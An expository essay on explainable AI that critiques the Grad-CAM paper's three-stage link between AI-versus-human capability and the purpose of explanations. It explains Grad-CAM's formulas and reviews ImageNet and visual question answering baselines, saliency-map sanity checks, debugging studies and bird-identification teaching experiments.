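# Why AI capability relative to humans is not a single scale, and what that means for the purposes of transparency

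## The three-stage framing and what it assumes

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why AI systems produce their outputs. Most current systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so even their developers often cannot tell why a system gave one answer and not another. Anything that helps with this counts as transparency, from a written reason for a single decision to a heat map laid over a photograph. A developer may want transparency to debug a system, a doctor needs it to know when to rely on one, and a student may hope to use it to learn from a system that is better at the subject than they are.

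In a much-repeated passage, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues tie these reasons to how good AI is compared with people. The passage is from *Grad-CAM*, their paper on explaining image-recognition systems, presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2017. They divide the "evolution" of AI into three stages and give each an example and a goal.

In the first stage, AI is significantly weaker than humans and not yet reliable enough to deploy. The example is visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about a picture, such as what colour a fire hydrant is. Explanations at this stage should reveal how the system fails, so that researchers can focus their effort where it will help most. In support, the passage cites a 2016 analysis of visual question answering models by Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, and a 2012 diagnosis of errors in object detectors (programs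 that find and name the objects in a picture) by Hoiem and colleagues.

Once AI is on par with humans and reliably deployable, the goal becomes "appropriate trust and confidence" among users. The example is image classification, where a program assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, with a citation to Andrej Karpathy's 2014 blog post about competing against a neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Karpathy reports on the web page for his labelling tool that, with five guesses per picture from 1,000 categories, the best human labellers missed about 5.1 percent after a lot of training, and Google's network GoogLeNet missed 6.7 percent.

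When AI is significantly stronger than humans, as in chess or Go, the goal is machine teaching, which here means a machine teaching people to make better decisions. (Elsewhere the phrase can mean people teaching machines.) As evidence of superhuman strength, the passage cites the 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues on AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. For the teaching, it cites an experiment with pictures.

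That last reference is an odd fit, because *Becoming the Expert* (Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow, 2015) starts from the premise that people are extremely good at classifying images compared with machines. The paper's program taught novices to tell apart a few similar classes of butterflies, leaves, seabed species or handwritten Chinese characters. It showed a picture, asked the learner to name the class, revealed the right answer and updated its estimate of what the learner knew. It then chose the picture with the largest predicted reduction in the learner's future errors. Online workers taught this way scored 0.73 on average on new pictures, compared with 0.67 for workers taught with randomly chosen pictures.

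The method worked, but the teacher was not a superhuman classifier. It had the correct labels from the start, and human experts had supplied those for the butterflies and the seabed species. It chose examples and did not explain any decisions of its own. Johns and colleagues showed that a machine with stored correct answers can teach people who don't know them. That is useful, but it has little to do with whether AI has surpassed humans.

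### From a remark to a scheme

*Grad-CAM* introduces the three-stage framing in four sentences, the first beginning "broadly speaking", to motivate its work on heat maps. In the first full version, from October 2016 (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016), the middle goal was to establish trust with users, and the last was to teach people to make accurate predictions. By 2017 these had become appropriate trust and better decisions.

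Replacing trust with appropriate trust as the middle goal changes what counts as a good explanation. If the aim is to establish trust, an explanation succeeds whenever it makes users trust the system more. Appropriate trust means relying on the system where it is right and not where it is wrong, so a good explanation will sometimes lower a user's trust. In November 2016, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues condensed *Grad-CAM* to a few pages, keeping the formulas but omitting the three stages.

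Teaching materials have been less tentative. A set of university lecture slides on *Grad-CAM* condenses the passage into one slide headed "Three phases of AI", which lists AI < Human, AI ≅ Human and AI > Human, each with its purpose underneath. Guo's course slides, *Interpretability (XAI) Part 1*, list the stages under the question of why interpretability matters, without the "broadly speaking" or a citation on that slide. An online tutorial on *Grad-CAM* includes the sentence "Interpretability helps at 3 stages", followed by the same examples. Selvaraju also returned to the idea in a later talk to a Stanford group on medical AI, *Explaining Model Decisions and Fixing Them Through Human Feedback*, which went straight from the introduction to interpretability in different stages of AI evolution, according to Class Central's chapter list.

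In this hardened version, called here the three-stage framing, transparency serves debugging when AI is weaker than humans, trust when it is level with them, and machine teaching when it is stronger. This goes well beyond the original four sentences, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to them. But it is the version that students meet, and it is appealing because, if it is right, anyone who knows how good a system is also knows what its explanations are for.

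### How Grad-CAM works

The passage reached many classrooms through Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a method that has little to do with stages. Grad-CAM produces a saliency map, a heat map over an image showing which regions most influenced a model's output.

Grad-CAM applies to convolutional neural networks, the standard image-recognition systems of the 2010s. These networks pass a picture through many layers. A convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid of numbers that records where in the picture some pattern appears. A high number in the top left cell means the pattern is strongly present at the top left. The patterns grow more complex from layer to layer, and by the last convolutional layer they can correspond to parts of objects. After that layer, many networks combine all the cells to compute one score per category, which loses the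 information about position. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore base their explanation on the last convolutional layer, whose grids have 14 by 14 cells in the networks they mainly used.

Suppose someone wants to know what in a photograph led the network to "tiger cat". Write $s$ for the score of that category, number the cells of each feature map from 1 to $Z$, and write $F_{k,m}$ for the number in cell $m$ of feature map $k$. For every cell, the software works out how fast the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and one partial pass backwards through the network yields all the gradients at once. Averaging them over the $Z$ cells of a map gives a single weight, $a_k$, for that map:

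$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{k,1}} + \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{k,2}} + \dots + \frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{k,Z}}\right)$$

A large positive weight means that more of pattern $k$ would push the score for "tiger cat" up. A negative weight means that more of it would push the score down. The second formula multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces every negative total with zero (the operation that engineers call ReLU), which gives the heat $H_m$ in cell $m$:

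$$H_m = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k a_k F_{k,m}\right)$$

The result is a small grid that software can stretch over the photograph and colour in. Negative values are removed because they probably mark other things in the picture, and when they were kept, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the category in question.

Suppose a picture has a cat on the left and a dog at the top right, and a layer has two feature maps of four cells each. One map responds to stripes, with 4 at the top left, 2 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. The other responds to muzzles, with 5 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. If the weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 for stripes and −0.4 for muzzles, the top left cell gets 0.5 × 4 = 2 and the bottom left gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The top right gets −2, which becomes zero, so only the cat's side lights up. For "boxer", a breed of dog, the picture and feature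 maps are the same, but the weights might be −0.3 and 0.6. Then the top right cell gets 3 and every other cell ends at zero.

An earlier technique, class activation mapping, could already do this, but only for networks with one particular design, and engineers had to rebuild and retrain other networks to use it. Grad-CAM works on a finished network without changing it, which partly explains why it spread. The map shows where the evidence is, but not what about that region mattered. A warm patch over the cat does not show why the network chose "tiger cat" over some other cat, so Selvaraju and colleagues combine the map with a second, finer-grained method that brings out the stripes. Many variants have followed, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the whole family, warns against treating the maps as interchangeable, because a quick debugging tool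 and a faithful account of a decision are different things even when both appear as coloured patches.

Neither formula has a term for the accuracy of the network or of people. A developer can use the same map to look for a fault that a user consults to decide whether to believe the answer. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps for both purposes in their experiments on image classifiers, their example of AI on par with humans. Any link between a stage and a purpose has to come from an argument outside the method.

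### Purposes without stages

Other researchers wrote about the purposes of explanation in the same years but did not put them in order. *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), calls for explanations to ensure that algorithms are fair, find problems in training data and check that systems perform as expected. It then sorts explanation methods by what they explain. Some methods, including saliency maps such as Grad-CAM's, explain how a network gets from one input to one output. Others describe the information a network holds, and a few systems are designed to produce explanations themselves. The categories do not depend on how a system compares with people.

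Gilpin and colleagues are also stricter about trust than the 2016 wording of the Grad-CAM passage. They consider it fundamentally unethical to offer a simplified description of a system to increase trust if users cannot understand what the simplification leaves out. This concern applies to saliency maps, which are very simplified descriptions.

The same survey summarises a rival criterion from Doshi-Velez and Kim, who tie the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that a system's training objective leaves out something people care about. On this view, the need does not depend on how capable the system is relative to humans. A program might be better than any bank officer at predicting which borrowers will repay, yet have a training objective that contains nothing about discrimination. The bank would still have reason to ask what the program's predictions are based on.

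DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a large programme on explainable AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe its aim as creating systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust. This is the framing's middle goal, but the programme adopted it for all its work, without making it conditional on parity with humans.

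Later teaching material shows that the unordered kind of list survived alongside the scheme.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats debugging, understanding and trust as separate goals that researchers may choose between. It is pessimistic about debugging, the first stage in the framing, and reports no successful use of explanations for debugging a model so far. It does include part of the third stage, calling it essential to pass knowledge on to people if a model is doing something that humans cannot yet do.

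In a talk the same year, *Directions in Interpretability*, Fong (2023) gave science, trust and learning as the reasons for the research, again without putting them in a sequence.

### One scale or several tasks

Describing AI as "weaker" than, "on par" with or "stronger" than people assumes that the comparison has a single answer. Whether it does depends on how AI and human scores compare across different tasks.

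A capability profile is the set of scores a system or person has on many tasks or abilities. A single scale ranks every system and person as lower than, equal to or higher than any other. Profiles do not automatically produce such a ranking, but they do rank two parties when one dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one.

A system might score 90 at naming the species of bird in a photograph and 50 at answering questions about a photograph, while a person scores 60 and 70. Neither is better at both tasks, so anyone who wants a single verdict has to average the scores and decide how much weight to give each task.

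| Weight on birds | Weight on questions | System's average | Person's average | The system is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 65 | stronger |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 66 | 66 | level |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 60 | 67.5 | weaker |

The same four scores can produce all three stages. If $w$ is the weight on birds, the system's lead is $30w - 20(1-w)$, or $50w - 20$, which is positive when $w$ is above 0.4 and negative when it is below. More generally, whenever each party wins at least one task, either one will lead if a task it wins gets enough weight. This cannot happen under dominance. If the system had scored 75 on questions, it would be ahead on both tasks and would therefore lead under every choice of weights.

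Averages can still be useful when a job determines how much each task should count. A birdwatching club and a company that describes photographs to blind customers would weight the two tasks differently, and each would get a sensible answer to its own question. Neither answer would establish whether the system is stronger than the person in general. Even equal weights are a choice, since stretching the scale of marks on one test has the same effect as giving that test more weight.

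### What the framing needs

For a system's standing to reveal the purpose of its explanations, four things have to be true.

The three-stage framing assumes that a system is weaker than people, level with them or stronger than them on every task at once. The phrase "AI evolution" also suggests that AI as a whole is at one stage at a time. The assumption fails if AI is better than people at one task and worse at another. It is probably fairer to read the stages as applying to one task at a time, since the paper's examples are all tasks. That reading still assumes a single level of ability within each task, though, and a task such as image classification is made up of smaller ones. Selvaraju and colleagues seem to have seen this, as they limit their example to a set of categories "trained on sufficient data". When a user brings a photograph of something rarer, the system is no longer at parity,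 and the user may see no sign of this.

The framing also assumes that average performance indicates worst-case performance, meaning how the system does on the inputs it handles least well. Suppose a system and a person each classify 95 percent of pictures correctly. The person is equally accurate on every kind of picture, while the system is always right on nine tenths of them and right only half the time on the remaining tenth, which were taken at night. Their average accuracy is the same, so the framing calls for trust. But the developers have an obvious fault to fix, and a user who assumes the system is 95 percent accurate on every kind of picture will trust it far too much on night pictures and slightly too little on the rest.

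The passage makes this harder to notice by pairing "on par with humans" with "reliably 'deployable'", although systems often reach one without the other. A spelling checker misses mistakes that a copy editor would catch, but people use it all day because those misses do little harm. Where one rare failure would do serious harm, matching the human average is not enough to make a system deployable.

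The three-stage framing also assumes that humans are one group. In practice, researchers compare a system with a human baseline, which is the score achieved by a particular set of people, and the choice of people can decide the result. For ImageNet, the contest's organisers relied on expert annotators who had first practised on a few hundred images, as they explain in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. The baseline in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) is instead untrained people, and the paper's networks name bird species significantly better than they do. The paper's explanations marked a region in each of two photographs, chosen so that replacing the first region with the second would push the network towards the other species. People who studied these explanations along with example pictures learned to tell the birds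 apart better than people who had only the examples.

Relative to those learners, the network was well into the third stage. An ornithologist might place the same network lower, and the comparison with untrained people does not settle the matter. Teaching in this case required the network to outperform only the learner, not all humans, much as it did for Johns and colleagues.

The fourth requirement is that a system's ability relative to humans determines what its explanations are for. This is partly right, because a system can teach a person only if it has some knowledge or skill that the person lacks. But explanations still serve other purposes when a system can teach. A program that beats every human can still have faults that its developers want to find, and its users still have to decide when to follow it.

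The framing would be easier to defend if the purposes accumulated, with debugging at first, then debugging and trust, and finally debugging, trust and teaching. Selvaraju and colleagues write of a single "goal" at each stage, which suggests that each purpose replaces the last, though the passage is so short that the wording may not mean much. The cumulative version is also less useful. Someone deciding what an explanation should do would learn from it only that a bad model is bad for teaching people. Who is asking, and the consequences of a mistake for them, seem like better guides. A hospital's software supplier might want a heat map to find a bug, a radiologist to decide whether to believe a diagnosis, and a trainee to learn where to look. All three would be using the same program, and its rank against "humans" would be the same each time.

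## Image questions and image classification: the examples of AI below and level with humans

In 2016, visual question answering was a fair example of a task that AI did worse than people. Antol and colleagues published the standard test in 2015. They collected photographs, paid online workers to write questions about them, and gathered ten people's answers to each question. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it. Under the same scoring, people got about 83 percent and the best model in the paper got about 58 percent.

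People score below 100 percent because they disagree with each other, for instance about whether a sofa is brown or tan. The human score therefore measures how often one person agrees with the rest, and a model can beat it by predicting the most popular answer better than a typical person does.

Most models of the time chose from a fixed list of about 1,000 common answers. One network turned the photograph into numbers, another did the same with the question, and a final step combined the two to pick an answer. The 2016 analysis by Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, which the Grad-CAM passage cites, found that such models often settled on an answer after only half of the question and often gave the same answer whichever photograph came with it. They also did badly when a question or picture was unlike anything in their training data.

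The test itself encouraged some of this. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues pointed out that "tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of the questions beginning "What sport is", so a model could do well on them without using the picture. They released a second version of the test in which each question comes with two similar photographs and has a different answer for each.

All of this work was debugging, as the three-stage framing would predict, but it made little use of saliency maps. Agrawal and colleagues changed the inputs and recorded what happened to the answers. Selvaraju and colleagues did apply Grad-CAM to visual question answering, but mainly to check the maps. When the model was asked what colour a fire hydrant was, the map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

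The researchers also covered patches of each picture and compared the drop in the answer's score with their maps. The rank correlation was 0.60, where 1 means that both methods put the regions in the same order and 0 means no relation. For an older method called guided backpropagation, it was 0.42. The correlation between the researchers' maps and maps of where people looked to answer the same questions was only 0.136, which is better than chance but low. So the maps seem to have reflected what the model used, and the model seems to have used rather different parts of the picture from people. But the paper has no example of the researchers using a map to find and then fix a fault in a question-answering model.

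Models passed the human score on visual question answering in 2021, when researchers at Alibaba reported 81.26 percent on the second version of the test, compared with 80.83 percent for people. On a single scale, that result would move the task from the first stage to the second.

People remained far better than AI models at answering some questions about pictures, including very easy ones. In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading models questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross, and the models averaged less than 60 percent correct. On ClockBench, a 2025 test of reading analogue clocks, people got about 89 percent right and the best model about 13 percent.

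AI has improved a lot since, so these scores are a poor guide to the newest models of late 2026, but they still show the order of events. Models matched people on a broad mixture of questions about photographs years before they could reliably tell the time from one. During those years, developers still had obvious faults to look for in models whose overall scores were level with humans.

### Where "on par" came from

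The claim that AI had drawn level with people at image classification rests on very few people. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), by the contest's organisers, compares that year's winner, GoogLeNet, with two human annotators. One of them, Karpathy, practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 others and got 5.1 percent wrong. GoogLeNet got an estimated 6.8 percent of the same 1,500 wrong. The other annotator practised on 100 pictures, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong, while GoogLeNet got 5.8 percent of those wrong.

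GoogLeNet was therefore somewhat weaker than one trained person and much stronger than another. Practice probably explains much of the difference between the two people, since almost half of the weaker annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

The organisers also went through the mistakes made on the 1,500 pictures, about 76 by Karpathy and 102 by GoogLeNet, and estimated their causes. The table leaves out some smaller groups of mistakes.

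| Cause of the error | GoogLeNet's errors | Karpathy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Small or thin object, such as an ant on a stem | 22 | 0 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract version | 6 | 0 |
| Several objects in one picture | 24 | 12 |
| Similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
| Annotator unaware of the category | – | 18 |

Karpathy and GoogLeNet got only 30 of the same pictures wrong. Karpathy could recognise a quill from a few feathers near someone's hand, and GoogLeNet could tell apart many of the more than 120 kinds of dog in the collection. Each was better on some kinds of picture, even though the three-stage framing treats image classification as a single item. The overall gap of 1.7 points therefore depends on how many pictures of each kind the contest included.

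Accuracy also varied widely between categories. For each one, the organisers took the best result that any entry had achieved from 2012 to 2014. These results were perfect in 121 categories, mostly animals judging by the examples, but fell as low as 59 percent among the hardest, which included "hook", "velvet" and "restaurant". A user who relied on the average of 94.6 percent would have slightly underestimated accuracy on animals such as foxes and greatly overestimated it on objects such as hooks.

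Networks soon beat Karpathy's error rate of 5.1 percent. Researchers at Microsoft reported 4.94 percent in February 2015, and their new design, ResNet, reached 3.57 percent by the end of that year. By this measure, AI was already ahead of the best human result when the Grad-CAM paper described it as on par with humans.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) reached a different conclusion through a more careful comparison, a year-long experiment with five trained labellers. ImageNet gives each picture one correct category, even if the picture shows a desk with a lamp, a mouse and a keyboard on it. The labellers therefore first recorded every category that applied to each of 40,000 pictures. When they were then tested on all 1,000 categories, only the latest models from 2020 matched the best of them. On the 590 categories of objects rather than living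 things, people were still 4 percent ahead of the best model.

Shankar and colleagues also tested people and models on ImageNetV2, a newer set of pictures that imitates the original. People did equally well on both sets, but every model did worse on the new one, and people's lead on objects grew to 10 percent. This matters for trust because users' own pictures resemble a new test set more than the one researchers have spent years trying to score well on.

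In 2017, networks were stronger than people by the contest's error rate, roughly level with them according to the Grad-CAM paper, and still weaker than the best labeller by the standard that Shankar and colleagues later applied. The systems were the same in each case, and the verdicts differ because the comparisons used different people, pictures and marking schemes.

Some labels in the answer key are also wrong. The contest's organisers estimated the share at about 0.3 percent, based on the 1,500 pictures that Karpathy labelled. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, used software to flag suspicious labels and online workers to check them, and estimated that at least 6 percent of labels were wrong in ImageNet's validation set (pictures kept aside for checking models). The two estimates cover different pictures and use different methods. But if the higher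 one is even roughly right, a gap of one or two percentage points between a person and a network is hard to interpret, although allowing five guesses reduces the problem.

The remaining errors of strong models include both bad labels and real failures. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviews every mistake that a few top models made on a version of ImageNet that accepts several answers per picture. The best models were right more than 97 percent of the time. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes turned out to be acceptable answers, so the models were better than their scores suggested. But human reviewers considered about 40 percent of the remaining mistakes obviously wrong.

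The harder tests that researchers now use have the same problem. Building a test from the pictures that models get wrong also brings in pictures with wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that the best model's accuracy on one such test rose from 42.5 to 53.0 percent when corrected labels were also accepted. For the five most accurate models, between 31 and 37 percent of the original errors were on pictures that the study's judges considered mislabelled. The original scores therefore partly measured mistakes in the test, which makes them weaker evidence that AI was still poor at recognising images.

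### Debugging and trust in the Grad-CAM experiments

If image classification was at the second stage, the purpose of explaining image classifiers should have been to build appropriate trust. Selvaraju and colleagues did run an experiment on trust, but their clearest practical success with a classifier was in debugging.

In "Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization", researchers further trained VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses. They used the top 250 relevant pictures for each occupation from a popular image search engine. The classifier did well on its validation pictures but was right only 82 percent of the time on a more balanced set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, and the classifier labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

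The cause was in the search results, where 78 percent of the pictures of doctors showed men and 93 percent of the pictures of nurses showed women. A program that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right on 85.5 percent of pictures like these, but on only half of a set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. Selvaraju and colleagues added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the total for each job the same, and retrained the network, which raised its accuracy to 90 percent.

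This looks like a counterexample to the claim in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that there were no known successful uses of explanations for debugging. The repair clearly worked, but the paper has no comparison with developers who lacked the heat maps, so how much the maps contributed is uncertain. Sorting the network's mistakes by the sex of the person in the picture would probably have revealed the same fault.

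In a second, smaller debugging example, Selvaraju and colleagues collected pictures that VGG-16 had misclassified on ImageNet and made maps for both the right category and the one the model had predicted. Some errors came from ambiguous pictures, and others that had seemed absurd made sense once the map showed which part of the picture had led to them.

The trust experiment compared VGG-16 with AlexNet, an older network. On the study's photographs, VGG-16 scored 79.09 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, and AlexNet scored 69.20. The researchers kept only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so that nobody could tell the networks apart by their answers. They then showed 54 online workers the category and a map from each network, and asked which network seemed more reliable. A score of 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, 1 that it was slightly more reliable,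 and 0 that the two were equal. Negative scores favoured AlexNet.

The average score was 1.00 with maps from guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those fine-grained maps by Grad-CAM's coarser ones. The workers therefore favoured the better network in both conditions, and adding Grad-CAM made the preference somewhat stronger.

The result is interesting because the workers had only the maps to go on, but it falls short of showing appropriate trust. Their task was closer to choosing between two products, since both networks were right about every picture in the study and the workers never had a wrong answer to reject.

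Selvaraju and colleagues did not test teaching at all.

### Whether heat maps help people find faults

The doctor and nurse example made heat maps look like a good debugging tool, and later researchers tested whether they are. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights (the numbers it had learned) with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. Any map that explains what the network has learned should then change a lot.

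Grad-CAM's maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same however many layers they scrambled. In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised the shuffled labels. Grad-CAM passed this test too, and its maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still produced plausible-looking maps of handwritten digits. Some methods' maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no access to the network.

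The workers in the trust experiment had seen Guided Grad-CAM maps. A map that hardly changes when random numbers replace everything a network has learned is a doubtful basis for trusting that network, yet the workers did pick out VGG-16. One possible reason is that AlexNet and VGG-16 have different architectures, which alone can affect how a map looks. In that case, the workers may have been responding more to sharper pictures than to better reasons. The experiment cannot settle this because it compared only one pair of networks.

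*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the 2018 sanity checks depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the right label. A trained network's map should highlight that object, while a random network's map should not. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradient maps both passed this modified test, so failing the 2018 checks does not prove that a method is useless. The paper also concedes the deeper problem that, in general, nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a network would be.

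One way around this problem is to plant a fault in a network and see whether people find it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures of birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The network learned the backgrounds, and was 97 percent accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. The saliency maps they tested, which did not include Grad-CAM, correctly highlighted the background.

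People made limited use of the saliency maps. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. With three kinds of saliency map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong areas, but they did not firmly reject the classifier. They did reject one trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they overwhelmingly judged it by its visibly wrong answers rather than by the maps.

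*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeats the wrong-label case with a program in place of the human tester. The program could detect the fault from the classifier's predictions alone. When it received saliency maps, its accuracy was between 50 and 65 percent.

In these studies, people could easily see where the animal was and compare the maps with that. Developers often face a harder problem, because they do not know what fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis from X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, but the engineer does not know this.

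They randomly assigned 200 people to be warned about possible faults of this kind or not. The participants then rated dog-breed classifiers using saliency maps, lists of influential training pictures, scores for human concepts such as stripes, or only the classifier's predictions. Without a warning, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 3 with every kind of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations made people a little more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. With a warning, only the concept scores led people to reject it, lowering the median rating to 2.

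The same researchers also examined the maps without human judges. Saliency maps could confirm that a network relied on a visible tag if someone already suspected the tag and tested pictures containing it. They were poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background, and they also highlighted the tag for networks that did not depend on it. The researchers did not test Grad-CAM here either, so these results do not apply to it directly.

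The doctor and nurse classifier was a favourable case by these standards. The fault was visible and appeared in ordinary pictures, and many developers would think to check for sexism in pictures of doctors and nurses.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did include Grad-CAM, and their results are more encouraging in places. They tested 1,150 people with a simple idea: if an explanation helps someone understand a network, that person should be able to predict its answers to new pictures. Participants studied five pictures along with the network's answers and, in most conditions, a map for each. They then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without any maps. They did this three times. The measure of usefulness at each point is a ratio:

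$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{\text{share of answers predicted after training with maps}}{\text{share of answers predicted after training without maps}}$$

One network distinguished huskies from wolves, but relied on backgrounds such as snow. Another separated two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third was ResNet-50, which often confused kit foxes and red foxes on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of the networks' answers that people predicted correctly in the final session, and the usefulness of Grad-CAM over all three sessions, where a ratio above 1 means that the maps helped.

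| Task | Without maps | With Grad-CAM | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9 | 84.1 | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 78.6 | 82.4 | 1.10 |
| Kit foxes and red foxes | 58.8 | 54.1 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was the best of the six methods at exposing the husky network's reliance on backgrounds. On leaves, three other methods helped by a statistically significant amount, but Grad-CAM did not. No method helped with the foxes, where half of the pictures were ones the network had got wrong.

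Colin and colleagues suspect that the foxes were difficult because a heat map shows only where the evidence is. A viewer learns something from seeing the heat on the background for a wolf and on the animal for a husky, but if it is on the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether long ears or pointed ones matter. Consistent with this, the methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike. Three tasks are suggestive evidence at best. If the explanation is right, though, a heat map's usefulness depends on which two categories the viewer is comparing, and this has no fixed connection to whether the network is better or worse than people.

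### Teaching people to name birds

Predicting a network's answers about leaves is close to learning to identify the leaves. Several researchers have used networks to teach people to identify birds. The networks learned from labelled photographs of 200 species, many of which untrained people find very hard to tell apart.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* used a VGG-16 network that named the right species for 79.4 percent of test pictures, and taught 26 machine learning graduate students to tell species apart. Each session covered two species, called Alpha and Bravo, with nine pictures for practice and five for the test. After a wrong answer in practice, some students learned only that it was wrong, others saw a Grad-CAM map, and others saw matching regions in two photographs that marked how the species differed. They had no help during the test.

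Students who had seen the matching regions were right 78.77 percent of the time, compared with 74.29 percent for those who had seen Grad-CAM explanations and 71.09 percent for those who had learned only that they were wrong. The differences are in the expected order, but the evidence for them is weak. The paper reports 87 percent confidence that the matching regions were better than no explanation, below the usual 95 percent, and only 51 percent confidence that they were better than Grad-CAM. A smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning had a larger gap, with 72.4 percent right for the matching regions and 61.7 percent without explanations.

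The students' 78.77 percent and the network's 79.4 percent are not comparable, because a student choosing between two species would be right half the time by guessing, while a network choosing among 200 would almost never be right.

Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, designed explanations specifically for the question "why this species and not that one?" Their method gives each location in a photograph three numbers. These represent how strongly it supports the network's chosen species, how strongly it supports the rival, and how far it contributes to the network's confidence. If $p$, $r$ and $c$ are these numbers and $r_{\max}$ is the highest value of $r$ anywhere in the picture, the heat at that location is

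$$d = p\,(r_{\max} - r)\,c$$

Suppose $r_{\max}$ is 1. A throat with $p = 0.9$, $r = 0.2$ and $c = 0.9$ scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. A wing that supports both species, with $p = 0.9$, $r = 0.8$ and $c = 0.9$, scores about 0.16. An ordinary saliency map for the chosen species would make the throat and the wing look equally important. Repeating the calculation on a photograph of the rival species, with the roles of the two species reversed, gives a pair of regions to compare.

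For their teaching experiment, Wang and Vasconcelos chose two warblers that people cannot tell apart by colour alone. Before the teaching, the learners answered "Don't know" to every picture. They then studied ten pairs of photographs in which only the highlighted regions were bright, and afterwards named the right species 95 percent of the time. Learners who saw random regions highlighted instead reached 60 percent, and those who saw the whole photographs reached 77 percent.

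These comparisons make the experiment more convincing than a before-and-after score would. People learned a good deal from photographs alone, and more when the photographs had well-chosen highlights. Badly chosen highlights were worse than none, because they hid useful parts of the bird. Colin and colleagues found a similar but milder effect in two of their three tasks, where people were slightly worse at predicting the network after seeing maps unrelated to it. The warbler experiment's weakness is that it covers only one pair of species.

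Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) used 155 pairs in *Making Heads or Tails* and also hid the species' names, since a name like "red-headed woodpecker" gives the answer away. In their own explanations, the two highlighted regions also had to show the same body part, so that a learner would compare a beak with a beak, not a wing. The 25 online workers they hired studied ten pairs of photographs for each pair of species, with everything outside the highlighted regions blurred, and then classified ten test images.

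Workers who had seen these explanations were right 80.5 percent of the time. The figure was 77.4 percent for the method from *SCOUT* and 76.7 percent for the one from *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. When Vandenhende and colleagues picked photographs for which their method was better at matching body parts, the scores were 82.1, 62.8 and 64.3 percent respectively. This is good evidence that matching parts helps people learn. However, there was no group without explanations, so the experiment does not show how much any of the three methods adds to plain photographs. The drop from 95 percent on one pair of warblers to 77.4 percent on a wide range of birds is also a reason not to rely on the earlier figure, although the displays were not identical.

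None of the researchers compared a network with an ornithologist. For teaching, it was enough that the networks were better than the learners.

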